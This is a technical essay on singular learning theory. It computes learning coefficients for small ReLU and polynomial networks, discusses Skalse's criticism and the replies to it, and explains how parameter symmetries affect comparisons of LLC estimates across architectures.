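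Both solutions have k = 2. With standard normal inputs, the derivative J has rank 5 at both, so both quotients are regular and λ = 5/2. At a million samples, λ log n is 34.5 for each solution, compared with 48.4 for a regular model with seven parameters. The symmetry lowers this term by 13.8 for both solutions, so the reduction favours neither.

The bounded remainder can still differ between the two solutions. In matching quotient coordinates, the Hessian determinant is 13.6 times larger at the second solution. If the prior density is the same at both, the first has a free energy about 1.3 lower on average, and this difference does not grow with n.

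Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, notes that every weight vector of a regular model has the same complexity, d/2. Its solutions can therefore differ in accuracy but not in learning coefficient. The same is true of a model with a free symmetry and only regular quotients, except that the coefficient is (d − k)/2.

### Degeneracies at special weights

Carroll's series classifies the ways different weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent the same function. Rescaling and permutation are generic, meaning they apply at almost all weights. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) prove in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that the whole weight space has no other symmetries within a broad class of smooth maps that includes all analytic ones.

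They also count how many functions it takes to approximate every function in the model to within δ when the weights are bounded. For hidden layers of at least two units, this number grows like δ^−(d−k), where k is the number of units that can be rescaled. At δ = n^(−1/2), its logarithm is ((d − k)/2) log n plus a bounded term, which matches the complexity term for a regular quotient. The count is for the whole model, so it gives no reason to prefer one function in the model over another.

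Reversing the active sides of some units, as in the example above, is possible only if their contributions to the slope cancel. Only special functions meet this condition, but the reversal is discrete and leaves λ at 5/2.

Other degeneracies appear when the network has more hidden units than the function needs. An extra unit can have a zero outgoing weight, or it can switch on at the same inputs as another unit, so the two can be merged. If the inputs are bounded, a unit can also be inactive on all of them.

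A new calculation shows how these cases distinguish between solutions. It uses the same seven-weight network, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the target ReLU(x). The first hidden unit either computes the target alone or shares that task with the second.

| Second hidden unit | k | (d − k)/2 | λ | λ log n at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| zero outgoing weight, bend away from 0 but inside the input range | 2 | 5/2 | 2 | 27.6 |
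| can be merged with the first unit | 2 | 5/2 | 11/6 | 25.3 |
| inactive on every input | 2 | 5/2 | 3/2 | 20.7 |

In every row, K grows quadratically with errors in the slope, the position of the bend and the output bias, which together contribute 3/2. In the first row, the second unit's outgoing weight contributes another 1/2, while its incoming weight and bias have no effect. In the last row, none of the second unit's weights has any effect.

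When the units can be merged, they can share the slope in any proportion at no cost. Moving their bends a distance τ apart, with the average position fixed, leaves an error whose height and width are both proportional to |τ|. K therefore grows like |τ|³, which contributes 1/3. (This K is not analytic, so Hironaka's theorem does not apply, but the volume calculation is direct.)

Rescaling acts freely in all three rows and lowers the bound by the same amount, so the differences in λ come entirely from the extra unit. A solution with an inactive unit has a complexity term 6.9 lower than one with a zero outgoing weight, although both compute the same function.

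### Skalse's polynomial

Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* argues that the free energy formula explains why neural networks have the capacity to generalise well. As n grows, the posterior prefers the most accurate weights with the lowest λ. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that low λ need not go with simple functions. His example is a model with 15 parameters,

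f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅,

and a single data point, (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse considers the constant function 1 the best solution because it is the simplest. He claims that x⁴ has the lowest coefficient, because more directions in weight space leave the function unchanged there.

However, the learning coefficient λ is the same for every target that the model can represent. With normally distributed inputs, K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients. Each coefficient is a product of single weights, which contributes 1/2 to λ whether its target is zero or not, so λ = 5/2. The model has 15 weights, and the rescalings within the five products together form a group of dimension 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so λ also equals (15 − 10)/2.

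If all the data are at x = 1, as in Skalse's example, K is ½(f(1) − 1)². The derivative of f(1) with respect to θ₁ is always 1, so the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension 14. The local coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on this surface, so λ again does not favour x⁴.

The model is nevertheless biased towards x⁴. With normal inputs, each product of j weights that has a target of zero adds j − 1 to the global multiplicity. The multiplicity is therefore 11 for the target x⁴ and 7 for the target 1, so the free energy is lower for x⁴ by 4 log log n plus a bounded term. At a million samples, 4 log log n is about 10.5.

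The bias is also large at a fixed tolerance. With every weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the volume of weights that reproduce all five coefficients to within 0.01 is about 5,300 times larger for the function ½x⁴ than for the constant function ½. A product of five such weights is often close to zero and rarely close to ½.

A different model supports Skalse's general claim about λ. The network f(x) = a³ + bx⁴ can represent any combination of a constant and x⁴. With normally distributed inputs, λ is 1 if the target is 1. If the target is x⁴, λ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, because K grows like a⁶ near a = 0. This model has no continuous symmetry, so the lower coefficient comes from the degeneracy at a = 0.

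### Replies to the criticism

One reply in the discussion of Skalse's post suggests that the example is pathological because its symmetries are the same at every point, unlike local degeneracies in ReLU networks. For example, if two neighbouring linear pieces of a ReLU network's function line up, the bend between them disappears, and the hidden bend can move without changing the function until it reaches the next bend.

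The reply is right that generic rescalings do not separate the coefficients. But the polynomial model's symmetries vary between points. Points where weights are zero can have continuous stabilisers, and the extra multiplicity comes from these points. The reply also proposes measuring each coefficient relative to the model's maximum, which would remove a shared reduction of k/2.

Another reply uses the example of a width-4 model trained on data from a width-3 network. The spare unit gives the best solutions extra flat directions, so data from a smaller network should lead to a lower λ. This is consistent with the small ReLU network, where λ can fall to 3/2 when the target needs one unit but is 5/2 when it needs two. Skalse asks whether this argument assumes that the network's bias matches the problems people care about. He accepts that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks,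 but argues that the general theorems do not establish this.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, separates two questions in the same discussion. The first is how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, given the large penalty in BIC. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from open problems such as whether the large-n limit is appropriate in practice. He regards the second question, why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, as unresolved. Skalse agrees that his own criticism concerns the second question.

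A shared symmetry is relevant only to Murfet's first question. It lowers the complexity term below BIC's, but if a solution that memorises the data and one that generalises have orbits of the same dimension, it lowers the term equally for both. Skalse also thinks redundant parameters are not enough to explain generalisation, because the same networks can often fit random labels.

Skalse also doubts that the posterior concentrates where families of solutions cross. His example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), whose solutions are the two axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, only about 10% of the low-loss area has both coordinates within 0.1 of zero. For the analytic loss (xy)², the share is 69% when the low-loss area is where the loss is below 10⁻¹², and it tends to 100% as that threshold shrinks. This concentration comes from the higher multiplicity at the crossing, since λ is no lower there.

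Another objection is that real datasets are finite. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the large-n formula can have very large errors for networks with many weights. Orbit directions never add a power of n, but orbits can differ in volume, as they do in Skalse's model, and at finite n that difference can matter more than λ.

### Comparing LLC estimates

Within one architecture, the contribution of a shared symmetry cancels when one LLC estimate is subtracted from another, so there is no need to calculate k. A difference in estimated LLC between two training checkpoints must come from other degeneracies, a change in the stabiliser or an error in the estimates. If the two weight vectors are on the same orbit, the true difference is zero, which Hitchcock and Hoogland relied on for their benchmark.

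Two architectures with equal parameter counts but orbit dimensions k₁ and k₂ have different coefficients even if both quotients are regular:

λ₁ − λ₂ = (k₂ − k₁)/2.

For example, replacing ReLU with tanh removes the rescaling symmetry but leaves the number of weights unchanged. Deng and colleagues cite classical results showing that, under suitable conditions, a tanh network's function determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips. With 1,000 hidden units and regular quotients, the ReLU network's coefficient is therefore 500 lower than the tanh network's.

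The number of attention heads has a similar effect. For E = 4, one head of width 2 and two heads of width 1 both have 16 query and key weights, but their orbit dimensions are 4 and 2 respectively. If the quotients are regular, applying the formula from *Symmetries and Singularities* to each head gives coefficients of 6 and 7. At GPT-2 small's embedding width of 768, the same formula gives 47,104 for one head of width 64 and 48,128 for two of width 32.

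A free-energy comparison should include these differences, because the model with the larger coefficient has more independent ways to change its function. But they do not show that training reached a more degenerate solution in one architecture than in the other. Testing that requires comparing each estimate with its own bound, (d − k)/2. If both small attention models had an estimate of 5, the one-head solution would be 1 below its bound and the two-head solution 2 below.
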